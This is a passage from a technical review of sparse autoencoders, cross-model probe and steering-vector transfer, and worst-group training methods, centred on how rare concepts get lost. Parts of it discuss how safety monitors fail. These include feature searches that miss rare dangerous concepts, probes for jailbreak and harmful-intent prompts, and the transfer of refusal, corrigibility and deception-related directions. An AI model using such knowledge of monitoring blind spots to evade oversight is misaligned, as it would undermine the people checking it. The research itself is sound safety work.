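Each possibility needs its own test. Searching for a feature, as Templeton and colleagues did, shows whether a concept has one. Training a probe on $\hat x$ shows whether the reconstruction still contains the distinction in a form the probe can read. Running the rest of the model on $\hat x$ for inputs that contain the concept shows whether the later layers still use it. The 60% figure for boroughs measures only whether they have features. The model can list the boroughs, but it does so using its original activations, not $\hat x$.

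Which test matters depends on how a sparse autoencoder is used. Researchers mostly use them to study a model, which keeps running on its original activations. If a rare concept has no feature, the model is unaffected, but an analyst who searches the features for signs of danger may miss the concept. If the reconstruction permanently replaces the original activations, the model itself can lose the concept.

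### Purple feathers

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on image networks' outputs for bird photographs that annotators had labelled for 312 attributes, such as bill shape and wing colour. For each attribute, they found the group of up to three features whose activity best matched the labels.

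In an autoencoder with 256 features, the four images that most strongly activated the feature matched to cone-shaped bills all showed that attribute, and the same was true for brown upperparts. For purple underparts, none of the four did. Klotz and colleagues say the autoencoder had too little to learn from because very few photographs show purple underparts.

This is weak evidence about frequency because it is a single example, chosen to illustrate a failure, and the dictionary had fewer features than there were attributes. The search also found no small group of features that matched the colour, but the reconstruction may still have contained it.

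Their main score is more informative because it averages over attributes instead of images, so rare attributes count as much as common ones. On that score, every design did much worse than linear probes trained directly on the image network's outputs. The outputs therefore contained attribute information that no small group of features captured.

Larger dictionaries did not always help. Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder, which rises with dictionary size because of chance matches, and found that two of the four designs did best with 256 or 512 features. They also edited photographs to change one attribute at a time. In the TopK design, matches with the labels improved up to 2,048 features, but the matched features' response to the edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. The dataset is small, and in two designs the reconstruction error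 rose with dictionary size, so overfitting may explain part of this. These results don't contradict the frequency rule for language models, but they show that a larger dictionary is not a reliable remedy when data is limited.

### Feature absorption

A general feature can fail to activate on particular cases it should cover, even when the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose one feature stands for "starts with S" and others stand for particular words. On the word "short", the general feature may stay inactive because the feature for "short" already includes the information about its first letter. Researchers call this feature absorption. The general feature then means "starts with S, except for short and some other words", but its description doesn't show the exceptions.

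The sparsity penalty favours one combined feature over two separate ones. Suppose the activation for "short" has a part of size 1 for its first letter and a perpendicular part of size 1 for everything else. Two separate features reconstruct it with strengths 1 and 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature in the combined direction gives the same reconstruction with a strength of $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx 1.41$, for a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. A TopK limit also favours the combined feature, because it uses one active feature instead of two. Jin and colleagues proved the general result for both kinds of sparsity.

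In the driving example, a feature for "road sign" could stay inactive on hazard signs because a "hazard sign" feature already covers them. An analyst who used the general feature to collect images of road signs would miss the hazard signs, even though the autoencoder represented them perfectly.

The fidelity scores hardly change with absorption. Jin and colleagues compared four designs with 65,536 features each, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. Their absorption score measures how often a general first-letter feature fails because a more specific feature has replaced it. The table gives averages over five training runs.

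| Design | KL score (1 is perfect) | Absorption score |
|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.962 | 0.191 |
| OrtSAE | 0.962 | 0.082 |
| C2R | 0.963 | 0.066 |
| Matryoshka | 0.960 | 0.036 |

Absorption differs by a factor of five between designs whose KL scores differ by 0.003. Absorption also depends on the language model. The Batch TopK design scored 0.147 on Llama-3-8B and 0.007 on Qwen3-8B.

Jin and colleagues proposed C2R, which penalizes pairs of features that point in similar directions. The penalty is calculated over a whole batch of inputs and favors keeping a shared concept in one feature. It is weaker for features that are rarely active, so the researchers checked whether absorption affects rare concepts more.

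Across 26 first-letter features in a Batch TopK autoencoder, the correlation between absorption and letter frequency was slightly positive but not statistically significant ($r=0.301$, $p=0.135$). The rank correlation was 0.403 ($p=0.041$), which suggests that common letters may have slightly more absorption. The rare letters Q, J and X had absorption scores below 0.1, similar to or lower than those for C and S.

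With 26 points, the 95% confidence interval for $r$ is about −0.10 to 0.62, so rare letters are unlikely to fare much worse. But the test covers only a narrow range of frequencies, and even the rarest first letter is far more common than one token in a million, the level at which concepts began to lack features in Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary. The test also varies the frequency of the general concept, whereas in the road-sign example the rare concept is the specific one.

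### Recognising harmful intent

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse features help with a practical safety task, recognising harmful intent in users' prompts. The prompts included jailbreaks, which use special wording to get past a model's safeguards. The team trained probes on sparse-autoencoder features and linear probes directly on the activations, then compared the two on new kinds of jailbreak.

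They expected the sparse features to help because a probe that uses only a few interpretable features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training examples, and so should work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks. But the probes on sparse features did worse, while the linear probes performed almost perfectly and took little compute to train. The team decided to lower the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. It also reported that seemingly interpretable features are often inactive on inputs that contain their concept.

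The linear probes succeeded, so the activations contained harmful intent in an easily readable form. The results on sparse features may be weaker because the autoencoder failed to encode some of that information or spread it over many features. A linear probe on the reconstruction helps distinguish these explanations by measuring how much of the information survives the whole map. Researchers usually train autoencoders on general text, where harmful requests are probably rare, so the frequency rule may explain part of the gap. One possible remedy is to train specialised autoencoders on text where the concept is common.

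Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion on a wider set of probing tasks, chosen to include settings where concepts are hard to detect. Sparse features sometimes beat other methods on single datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary probes did not consistently improve results. Sparse features also seemed useful for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods then achieved similar results. The two studies are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

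Researchers disagree about what to conclude when a simple method matches a sparse autoencoder on some task. The task may just have been easier than it looked, which would make the result weak evidence against sparse autoencoders on harder tasks. It may also mean that few tasks need interpretability methods at all. Kantamneni and colleagues say that they cannot rule out uses on other tasks. According to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, it is reasonable to pursue a more ambitious version, but people should not believe that current autoencoders are already great. By December 2025, the DeepMind team had moved further towards practical work. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for judging methods on measurable tasks connected to safety goals instead of aiming to understand a model completely.

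A linear probe does best when researchers have already chosen a concept and can label it, as was the case with harmful intent. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it could in principle uncover a concept that nobody had thought to look for. The frequency rule limits this advantage for rare concepts, because an analyst browsing the features can find only concepts that have a feature.

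## Have rare or safety-relevant concepts been lost when carried between language models?

Researchers fit maps between two language models so that a probe or control built for one can be used on the other without retraining. This is safe only if the map preserves the concepts that matter, some of which, such as refusing a harmful request, may be rare in the data used to fit it. The earliest maps of this kind connected words in two human languages, and researchers directly tested how word frequency affected the maps.

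### Words in two languages

A word embedding is a vector that a program learns for a word from the contexts where it appears. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, recount how Mikolov and colleagues used a linear map in 2013 to match the embeddings of one language to those of another. Xing and colleagues later restricted the map to a rotation, and Conneau and colleagues fitted one without a dictionary. To translate a word, the program applies the map to the word's vector and picks the nearest word vector in the other language.

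When someone fits such a map on a dictionary, each pair of words usually counts once, so "the" has no more weight than "heron". But a rare word's vector is noisier because the program has fewer contexts to learn it from. Testing the map only on common words also doesn't measure its accuracy on rare ones.

*Don't Forget the Long Tail!* (2019) examined this with 40 dictionaries for five Slavic and five Romance languages. The dictionaries listed the inflected forms of each word, such as every person and tense of a verb. The best systems of the time did worse on less common words, and even on rare forms of common words. They performed well on frequent grammatical categories and on parts of speech with few forms, and less well as the forms became rarer or more numerous.

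The result for rare forms is informative because the word's meaning is familiar and only its form is unusual. However, it does not show whether the noisy vectors or the map caused the errors. A simple way of adding knowledge about word forms improved performance, which suggests that common forms of the same word contained some of the missing information.

### Hubs

Least-squares maps also merge words in a characteristic way called hubness. A few vectors in the target language are the nearest neighbours of a great many mapped vectors, so many different words get the same translation.

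One cause is that least squares shortens vectors. Subtract the averages, and let $x$ be a source vector, $y$ its correct target and $W$ the fitted matrix. On the data used for fitting,

$$\mathbb{E}\|y\|^2=\mathbb{E}\|Wx\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|y-Wx\|^2.$$

The mapped vectors are shorter on average than the targets, and $R^2$ is their mean squared length divided by that of the targets. At an $R^2$ of 0.25, the typical mapped vector is half as long as the typical target. A ridge penalty shortens the mapped vectors further.

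Suppose a word's correct translation has length 10, and the map gives a vector of length 3 in exactly the right direction, so the two are 7 apart. Suppose the target language also has a word vector $z$ of length 2. Whatever direction $z$ points in, it is at most 5 from the mapped vector, so the program picks $z$ over the correct translation. It does the same for every other word that the map shortens this much, and $z$ becomes a hub.

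Rare words are probably more vulnerable to this. If a word's meaning depends on a direction as faint as the hazard sign's, the word would lose most of what distinguishes it and end up close to some common word.

Many systems compare vectors by their cosine, which ignores length. That removes this cause, although hubs can still form when many vectors share a common direction. Conneau and colleagues proposed a correction called CSLS, which scores a candidate translation as

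$$2\cos(Wx,y)-r(Wx)-r(y),$$

where $r$ is a vector's average cosine with its nearest neighbours in the other language. A hub has close neighbours everywhere, so its $r(y)$ is large and its score falls.

Rotations preserve lengths, so if we replaced the ridge map in the hazard-sign example with the best rotation, the sign's gap would stay at 3 instead of shrinking to 0.25, and the car would brake. The rotation sends the sign's coordinate to the right place because the 100 common coordinates fill all the others.

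With hundreds of faint directions, the rotation would pair them based on tiny covariances, which a limited sample estimates poorly, so it might send one rare concept to the place of another. If the receiver has fewer dimensions than the sender, the fit also has to drop the directions with the least covariance.

### Carrying a direction

Recent work on language models mostly transfers single directions between models instead of whole activations. A direction can be used as a probe or as a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to push it towards a behaviour.

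*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) moved steering vectors between models of different sizes. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) connected unfamiliar models to a sparse autoencoder whose features already had labels, which avoids training and labelling a new autoencoder for each model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared how well probes and steering vectors work after the same transfer. Murphy and Brostow represented each word by the direction in the activations that most raises the model's tendency to produce it, then rotated these vectors from one model into another.

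| Study | Map | Fitted on | Concepts carried | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Least squares | Output vectors of 100,000 random tokens | Seven behaviours, including refusal, corrigibility and survival instinct; toxicity | Probability of choosing the answer that shows the behaviour; toxicity of generated text |
| Puri and colleagues | Five methods, of which a rotation did best | 500,000 text sequences | Labelled features, such as chess or dreams | Whether the matched features respond to the concept; steered text |
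| Sadeghi and Becker | Affine, with a ridge penalty | 12,800 texts from Wikipedia | Truthfulness, sentiment, "unknown" | Share of the effect of the receiver's own direction |
| Murphy and Brostow | Rotation | 6,000 words | 300 other words; seven character traits | Whether the word becomes the top candidate; share of the receiver's own effect |

According to Sadeghi and Becker, Chen and colleagues (2025) used affine maps to move sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors between models of different sizes in one family. Chen and colleagues tested probes and steering vectors on different pairs of models, so their results don't show which of the two transfers better. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) moved steering vectors between sizes and between families, using both affine maps and autoencoders.

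There is fairly good evidence that safety-relevant behaviours can survive transfer between models. Lee and colleagues report that steering vectors from two smaller Llama 3 models also steer the 8-billion-parameter one. They gave the model questions with two answers, one of which showed the behaviour, and measured how its choice shifted. But all the models in this test came from one family, share a tokenizer and probably share much of their training data. The only other family they steered was GPT-2. They did not test steering in Gemma 2, where they found little similarity between the models' embeddings.

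Murphy and Brostow transferred vectors for seven character traits between model families, using four instruction-tuned models. They mapped the vectors with a rotation fitted on the activations of 6,000 isolated words, with the trait words and words sharing their stems removed. In all 12 ordered pairs of models, the transferred vectors moved every trait they could test in the intended direction. On average, their effect was 0.57 times that of the receiving model's own vector, with an interval from 0.38 to 0.78.

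*Atlas-Alignment* includes an example closer to safety work. Puri and colleagues combined several labelled features into a query about secrets and deception and mapped it into Llama 3.1. The mapped query picked out two features in a middle layer that responded to related text, and it also steered another version of the model towards that theme. They chose these examples to illustrate the method, so the results show that such a transfer can work but not how often it fails.

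### Why probes travel better than steering vectors

Sadeghi and Becker have the most detailed results for single concepts. They used three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B) and fitted a map in each direction between every two. A steering vector is a displacement, so they applied the forward map to it. A probe is a set of weights $w$ that turns an activation of model A, $h_A$, into a score, so it has to travel through the map in the opposite direction. If $h_A\approx M_{B\to A}h_B+b$, then

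$$w\cdot h_A\approx (M_{B\to A}^\top w)\cdot h_B+\text{constant},$$

and $M_{B\to A}^\top w$ is the probe for model B.

Probes sent into Gemma through the forward map kept between −10% and 17% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probes, compared with 86% to 91% for the correct method. A concept can therefore seem lost because the researcher carried it the wrong way.

In the table, "probe kept" is the share of the receiver's own above-chance AUC that the carried probe reaches. "Steering kept" is the share of the receiver's own steering effect that carried steering reaches when both have the same small side effect on unrelated text.

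| Sender → receiver | $R^2$ on neutral text | $R^2$ on truthfulness / sentiment texts | Probe kept, truthfulness / sentiment | Steering kept, truthfulness / sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.56 | 0.16 / 0.33 | 0.81 / 0.89 | 0.64 / 0.93 |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.70 | 0.26 / 0.47 | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.44 / 0.72 |
| Qwen → Llama | 0.50 | 0.14 / 0.24 | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.54 / 0.65 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.69 | 0.25 / 0.37 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.70 |
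| Gemma → Llama | 0.48 | 0.15 / 0.23 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.62 / 0.70 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.53 | 0.13 / 0.28 | 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.69 / 0.81 |

Every map fits neutral text much better than text that expresses the concepts. The map from Llama to Gemma reproduces 70% of the variance on Wikipedia sentences but only 26% on true and false answers to questions. Part of this gap may come from the format of the texts, because short answers vary less than general prose, so the same error gives a lower $R^2$.

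How well a map fits neutral text is also a poor guide to how well it preserves a concept. The two maps that fit neutral text best, both into Gemma, kept the least steering effect for truthfulness. Only three models were tested, so a peculiarity of Gemma could explain this.

The biggest losses were in steering towards "unknown", which makes a model more likely to admit that it doesn't know an answer. On uncertain wrong answers, the carried vectors raised admissions by 30% to 79% as much as the receiver's own vector did. The probes for "unknown" kept 89% to 96% of their above-chance AUC.

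The probe figures understate the loss, because AUC changes little near its maximum. Sadeghi and Becker recomputed them in terms of $d'$, the distance between the two classes' average scores in standard deviations, and found that the probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 65% to 79% of it. A loss of this size can greatly increase false alarms for a rare concept. If both classes have normally distributed scores, an AUC of 0.96 means a $d'$ of about 2.5. Losing a third of that $d'$ lowers the AUC to 0.88, which still keeps 82% of the AUC above chance. But if the concept occurs in one text in 1,000 and the probe's threshold is set to catch half the cases, the same loss raises the number of false alarms per true case found from about 13 to about 99.

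Ridge maps can also rotate a steering vector towards common directions. In the hazard-sign example, suppose a steering vector has equal components along a common coordinate and the hazard-sign coordinate. The ridge map multiplies the first by 0.91 and the second by 0.08. After rescaling to unit length, the hazard-sign component falls from 0.71 to 0.09, so the vector points almost entirely along the common coordinate. A vector that pointed only along the hazard-sign coordinate would be unchanged after rescaling, because the map only shortens it.

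Sadeghi and Becker's method includes rescaling, and AUC doesn't depend on a probe's scale, so their tests can't detect when the map weakens a concept without removing it.

A carried vector's similarity to the target model's own vector did not always match its effect. The sentiment vectors carried from Llama and Qwen into Gemma produced 72% and 70% of the effect of Gemma's own vector, even though they pointed in essentially unrelated directions, with cosines of −0.17 and −0.02. Gemma's own vector seems to consist mostly of components that have nothing to do with sentiment. Comparing directions alone would have suggested that the concept was lost, when there was little loss in behaviour.

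### How common were the concepts in the fitting data?

None of these set-ups varies how often a concept appears in the fitting data and then measures how well the concept transfers, so the word-translation work remains the most direct evidence on frequency. But the fitting data differ between set-ups in ways that matter for a rare concept.

Lee and colleagues and Murphy and Brostow fitted their maps on lists that count each token or word once, so a token that appears once in a billion words has the same weight as a comma. This protects rare words, but only if they are on the list and the models have learned them. Lee and colleagues compared how each token relates to its ten nearest neighbours in different models. Most tokens had very similar relations across models, but some had a similarity of 0. Lee and colleagues suggest that these tokens are in the tokenizer but hardly appeared in training,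 so their vectors are still close to their random starting values. If so, the models share nothing about these tokens that a map could carry.

Lee and colleagues fitted their map on tokens, so it had no examples of refusal or corrigibility as behaviours. Murphy and Brostow's map likewise had no examples of the character traits, whose names they removed from their list. Both kinds of concept still carried over, so a concept can survive without being in the fitting data. In vision-language models, however, Gideoni and colleagues found that some concepts missing from the fitting data were lost. Broad traits plausibly survive because they share their directions with many ordinary words, so fitting the words also determines where the traits go. A rare concept with its own direction would be a harder test, as the hazard sign was.

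Puri and colleagues fitted their maps on running text, so a concept's frequency matters. They used half of their million sequences for fitting, or about 15 million tokens, in which a concept that appears on one token in a million would occur about 15 times. They kept only each feature's strongest response in each sequence, which helps because a single mention then marks a whole sequence of about 30 tokens. Even so, such a concept would affect at most about 15 of the 500,000 sequences.

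The labelled features set a stricter limit on which concepts can be found. Puri and colleagues used dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. If the rule that Templeton and colleagues found for Claude 3 Sonnet also holds here, a concept must appear about once per 16,000 tokens to have a 50% chance of its own feature in the smaller dictionary, or once per 65,000 in the larger. Rarer concepts would often have no feature of their own, so they could not be found by label with any map, although a combination of other features might approximate them.

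Sadeghi and Becker also used running text, but chose neutral passages. They do not report how often these contained false claims or emotional judgements, so their lower scores on the concept texts can't be attributed to rarity.

### The average over words

Murphy and Brostow's main test covered 300 words held out of the fit, in 56 ordered pairs of models from different families. At the middle layers, the intended word was the top choice among 2,500 candidates in 95.5% of tests with the rotated vector, 91.7% with a ridge map, and 98.2% with the receiver's own vector. The ridge map better reproduced the side effects of the receiver's own vector, such as raising "puppy" more than "carburetor" when steering towards "dog". Its rank correlation with those side effects was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the rotation.

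The 95.5% is an average over words, so the earlier bound $L/p$ applies. If 4.5% of all words fail, up to 45% of the rarest tenth could fail. Murphy and Brostow chose about 150 words from each tenth of the frequency range for their comparison of word geometry, but they pooled all ten groups in the alignment scores they report.

The vocabulary also leaves out the rarest words. It includes only lower-case words of more than three letters that are among the 40,000 most frequent in English and form a single token in all five model families. These limits leave 13,369 words and exclude names and many technical terms. The 2,500 candidates are less than a fifth of those words, so a word's closest relatives will often be missing from the list, and a map that merged the word with one of them would still pass.

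Another of their experiments does compare closely related concepts, though it carries vectors from language models into image classifiers. The classifiers learned to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered classes and never saw text. Rotating the vector for a class name into a classifier raised the score of the right class by an average of 3.10 nats relative to the other classes, which multiplies its odds by about 20. But about two thirds of the rise was shared with sibling classes, which have the same parent in a database of word meanings, as two breeds of terrier might. The right class rose more than all its siblings in only 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance.

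In more than half the tests, the vector had roughly the right effect but raised at least one sibling class as much as the intended class. The map may not be responsible for all of this, since the receiver's own vectors may also raise siblings. Still, this is the clearest case in these studies of a strong average effect alongside a weak distinction between neighbouring categories.

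## Can a map be trained and checked so that rare categories survive?

An average loss weights each category by its frequency, so a remedy has to give rare categories more weight. Some remedies need a category label on every training example, and others use only the size of each example's loss. Researchers have tested most of them on classifiers, and the few tests on maps used only maps from a space to itself.

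### Training for the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) in large networks. It replaces the average with the loss of whichever group does worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;L_g(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the trained parameters, which for a map are the entries of $T$, and $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$. The group frequencies no longer appear. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical reason for removing them. If groups of patients differ in which tests they had, a group's frequency reflects only how often doctors ordered that combination of tests.

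The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After drawing an example from a group, it multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss and $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescales all the group weights to sum to 1. It then takes an ordinary training step on the example, scaled by the group's weight. Groups with high losses gain weight until the network improves on them.

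Sagawa and colleagues tested this on three datasets, each with a misleading cue that usually matches the label. The cue is the background in Waterbirds, gender in CelebA (faces sorted by hair colour), and negation words such as "never" in MultiNLI (pairs of sentences sorted by whether one follows from the other). For comparison, they also tested balanced sampling, which draws from every group equally often. Each cell gives average accuracy and then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

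| Dataset | Smallest group in training | Ordinary training | Balanced sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Average accuracy falls by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Because the rare groups are small, even this drop can mean many more new mistakes than avoided ones. Among 1,000 CelebA faces, about 8.5 show blond men, the group on which ordinary training does worst. Group DRO makes at least 3.5 fewer mistakes on them and about 23 more on everyone else. The tradeoff is worthwhile if a mistake on a blond man matters at least seven times as much as a mistake on another face.

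*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) finds a similar trade-off. It infers the minority groups without labels and applies a correction in their favour. As the correction grew, average accuracy fell steadily, while worst-group accuracy generally peaked at an intermediate strength. A benchmark table in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) still uses Sagawa and colleagues' figures as reference values. The paper also reports that on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, group DRO scored 74.5% on the worst group and 78.9% on average.

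### What it would do to a map

None of these tests used a map between two networks, but we can work out the effect in the least-squares example. With a ridge penalty of 0.1, minimising the larger of the two group losses gives the same map as minimising the average loss would if half of all images showed a hazard sign. The last coordinate then has a variance of $9\times0.5\times0.5=2.25$, so the ridge factor is $2.25/2.35\approx0.96$. The gap is 2.87 instead of 0.25, and the car brakes however rare the sign is. The average squared error also falls slightly, because the penalty, rather than the common images, had been shrinking the coordinate.

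The drop in $R^2$ is larger for the rank-100 map, from 99.991% to 99.0%, because, as with oversampling, it can keep the hazard sign only by dropping a common direction. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the receiver used the dropped direction for.

Sagawa and colleagues proved that when the loss is convex, ordinary training with some fixed set of group weights has the same solution as group DRO. Direct matching with an affine map and squared error is convex, so oversampling by the right amount would do just as well, and group DRO mainly saves the work of finding that amount. Training a map through a frozen non-linear receiver is generally not convex, so the proof does not cover it. They give a non-convex example in which the best worst-group loss is 0.6 but every fixed weighting leads to a worst-group loss of 1.0.

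Training a map to copy the receiver's output is closely related to distillation, where a student network learns to copy a teacher's predictions. *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (2022) tests all nine combinations of ordinary, class-balanced and worst-class objectives for teacher and student. The receiver acts as the teacher for a map, so its training objective matters too, because a map that copies the receiver also copies its mistakes.

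### Why large networks need strong regularisation

A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so minimising the worst-group loss with group DRO gives no improvement over minimising the average loss. With default settings, Sagawa and colleagues got 41.1% worst-group test accuracy on CelebA with both methods, although both networks classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly in every group. *FairDropout* (2025) also reports a gap between training and test accuracy on CelebA's minority group and links it to memorised examples.

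Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the networks from fitting every training example. On CelebA they made the penalty on large weights 1,000 times stronger, and group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7%. On Waterbirds they made it 10,000 times stronger, and worst-group accuracy rose from 76.9% to 84.6%. Stopping training early worked about as well. For the language network trained on MultiNLI, only early stopping helped.

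This is consistent with the theory of minority collapse, in which strong penalties merge rare classes, because a strong penalty is dangerous with an average loss but useful with a worst-group loss. Under ordinary training, which minimizes average loss, the same stronger penalty lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%. A network that cannot fit every example will fit some poorly, and the objective determines which.

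Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. In the Waterbirds network, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a tunable constant. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

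Maps probably have less of this problem. An affine map fitted on many more examples than it has input coordinates usually can't fit them all exactly, so group losses stay above zero and the objective still affects the fit. But if there are few training pairs for the map's size, it can memorise them, and a low worst-group training loss is then weak evidence that rare categories survive.

### When the groups are wrong or the labels are scarce

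Group DRO protects only the groups in its list. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested group DRO and resampling with different ways of dividing the same data into groups. Some divisions raised worst-group accuracy, while others lowered it below that of an uncorrected network.

The mix of cases within a group can also change after training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed this mix in the minority group at test time, and one leading method's worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell by about 34.7%. In the driving example, a map trained to preserve hazard signs could still lose temporary ones if nearly all the training examples were permanent ones.

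Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several methods with little data and very strong misleading cues. Because they left the same cues in the validation data, it had too few minority examples to choose settings reliably. Automatic labelling of the groups also worked poorly under severe imbalance. Methods that use explanations of a network's decisions generally beat group DRO, and the most consistent of them adds artificially altered images to the training data. Bender helped develop that method, so an independent test would be useful.

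Deep feature reweighting needs group labels on only a small set of examples. It trains a network normally, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on data with equal numbers from every group. This works because ordinary training often learns the needed features even when the last layer weights them poorly. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports that the method fails completely when the network never learned those features, for example because the minority group was absent from training.

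Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, extend this to the choice of network. They save several versions during training, refit the last layer of each on balanced data, and then pick the version with the best worst-group accuracy, because a version that looks poor before refitting may have the best features. Their method averaged 87.0% worst-group accuracy, against 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels, but the figures for earlier methods come from other papers with their own protocols.

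This carries over to maps, because a stitching layer is already a single trained layer on top of a frozen network. Researchers could refit $T$ on a small set of pairs with equal numbers from each category. Those choosing between several senders could compare them after this refit.

### Guessing the groups from a network's features

If nobody has labelled the groups, a program can try to infer them. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method for this called GEORGE. It trains a network on the broad labels as usual and takes the activations just before the last layer. Within each labelled class, it compresses these activations to a few dimensions and clusters them. It then trains a new network by group DRO, with the clusters as groups, and keeps the version that does best on its worst cluster.

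Standard clustering often missed small clusters even when they were well separated. GEORGE therefore splits the data into more clusters than seem necessary and then discards the spurious ones.

It depends on the finding that a network's features often separate subclasses on which its classifier's accuracy differs widely. Sohoni and colleagues explain why there must be some separation. If two subclasses share a label and have identical activations, the classifier must be equally accurate on both, so a gap in accuracy implies a difference in the activations. Suppose accuracy is 95% on one subclass and 60% on another. On an equal mix of the two, guessing the first subclass when the classifier is right and the second when it is wrong would be correct $(0.95+0.40)/2=67.5\%$ of the time. The activations must therefore allow the subclasses to be told apart at least that well.

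In one set of skin photographs labeled only as benign or malignant, 70% of runs found a cluster of benign lesions of which at least 77% had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The lesions in that cluster were among the hardest for the network.

The table shows worst-subclass and overall accuracy in per cent. The task in U-MNIST is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5, and 95% of the 8s are missing from its training data.

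| Dataset | Ordinary training | GEORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3 / 97.3 | 76.2 / 95.7 |
| U-MNIST | 93.9 / 98.7 | 95.7 / 98.1 |
| CelebA | 40.3 / 95.7 | 53.7 / 94.6 |

Group DRO with the true subclass labels reached 89.3% on CelebA's worst group. GEORGE fell short of that because its clusters were rough. The cluster closest to blond men contained 88% of them, but they were only 14% of its members. Blond men make up 6% of blond faces, so the cluster must have held over a third of all blond faces, and training for it gave the men only modest extra weight. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered the features of a network pretrained on a huge image collection, 93% of the matching cluster were blond men and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. The pretrained features did worse on the other datasets. On the skin photographs, GEORGE did not improve the worst subclass, and overall AUC fell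 from 0.957 to 0.927.

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) hypothesizes that a subgroup's balance in the training data affects performance only if the network's activations separate that subgroup. In a network trained to tell odd digits from even ones, the activations separated low digits from high digits but not red digits from green ones. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) learns the hidden groups as part of the model and aims to reduce the worst group's risk.

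Sohoni and colleagues' argument can fail for maps because it holds only when both subclasses need the same answer. If a map gives hazard signs and ordinary signs identical activations, the policy does the same thing for both, which is right for one and wrong for the other, so accuracy differs even though the activations do not. The clustering therefore has to use the sender's activations, as in the search for subgroups. The pairs in each cluster could then serve as the groups for fitting $T$, but none of these studies tested this.

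### Tilting the loss

A tilted loss needs no groups at all. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, replace the average of $N$ losses $\ell_i$ with

$$\frac1t\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{t\ell_i}\Big).$$

The user chooses the tilt $t$. The formula approaches the ordinary average as $t$ approaches 0, and the largest single loss as $t$ grows. During training, example $i$ gets the weight $e^{t\ell_i}/\sum_j e^{t\ell_j}$.

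Suppose a map has a loss of 0.01 on 999 common images and 5 on a single hazard sign.

| Tilt $t$ | Tilted loss | Weight of the hazard sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.146 | 12.8% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 95.6% |
| 10 | 4.31 | almost 100% |

A second map has a loss of 0.02 on every image, including the hazard sign. The map that fails on the sign has a lower ordinary average, 0.015, but any tilt above about 0.25 reverses the ranking.

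Li and colleagues proved that, for a family of simple models that includes linear and logistic regression, raising the tilt never increases the best solution's largest loss and never decreases its average loss. The proof therefore covers affine direct matching but not training through a deep receiver.

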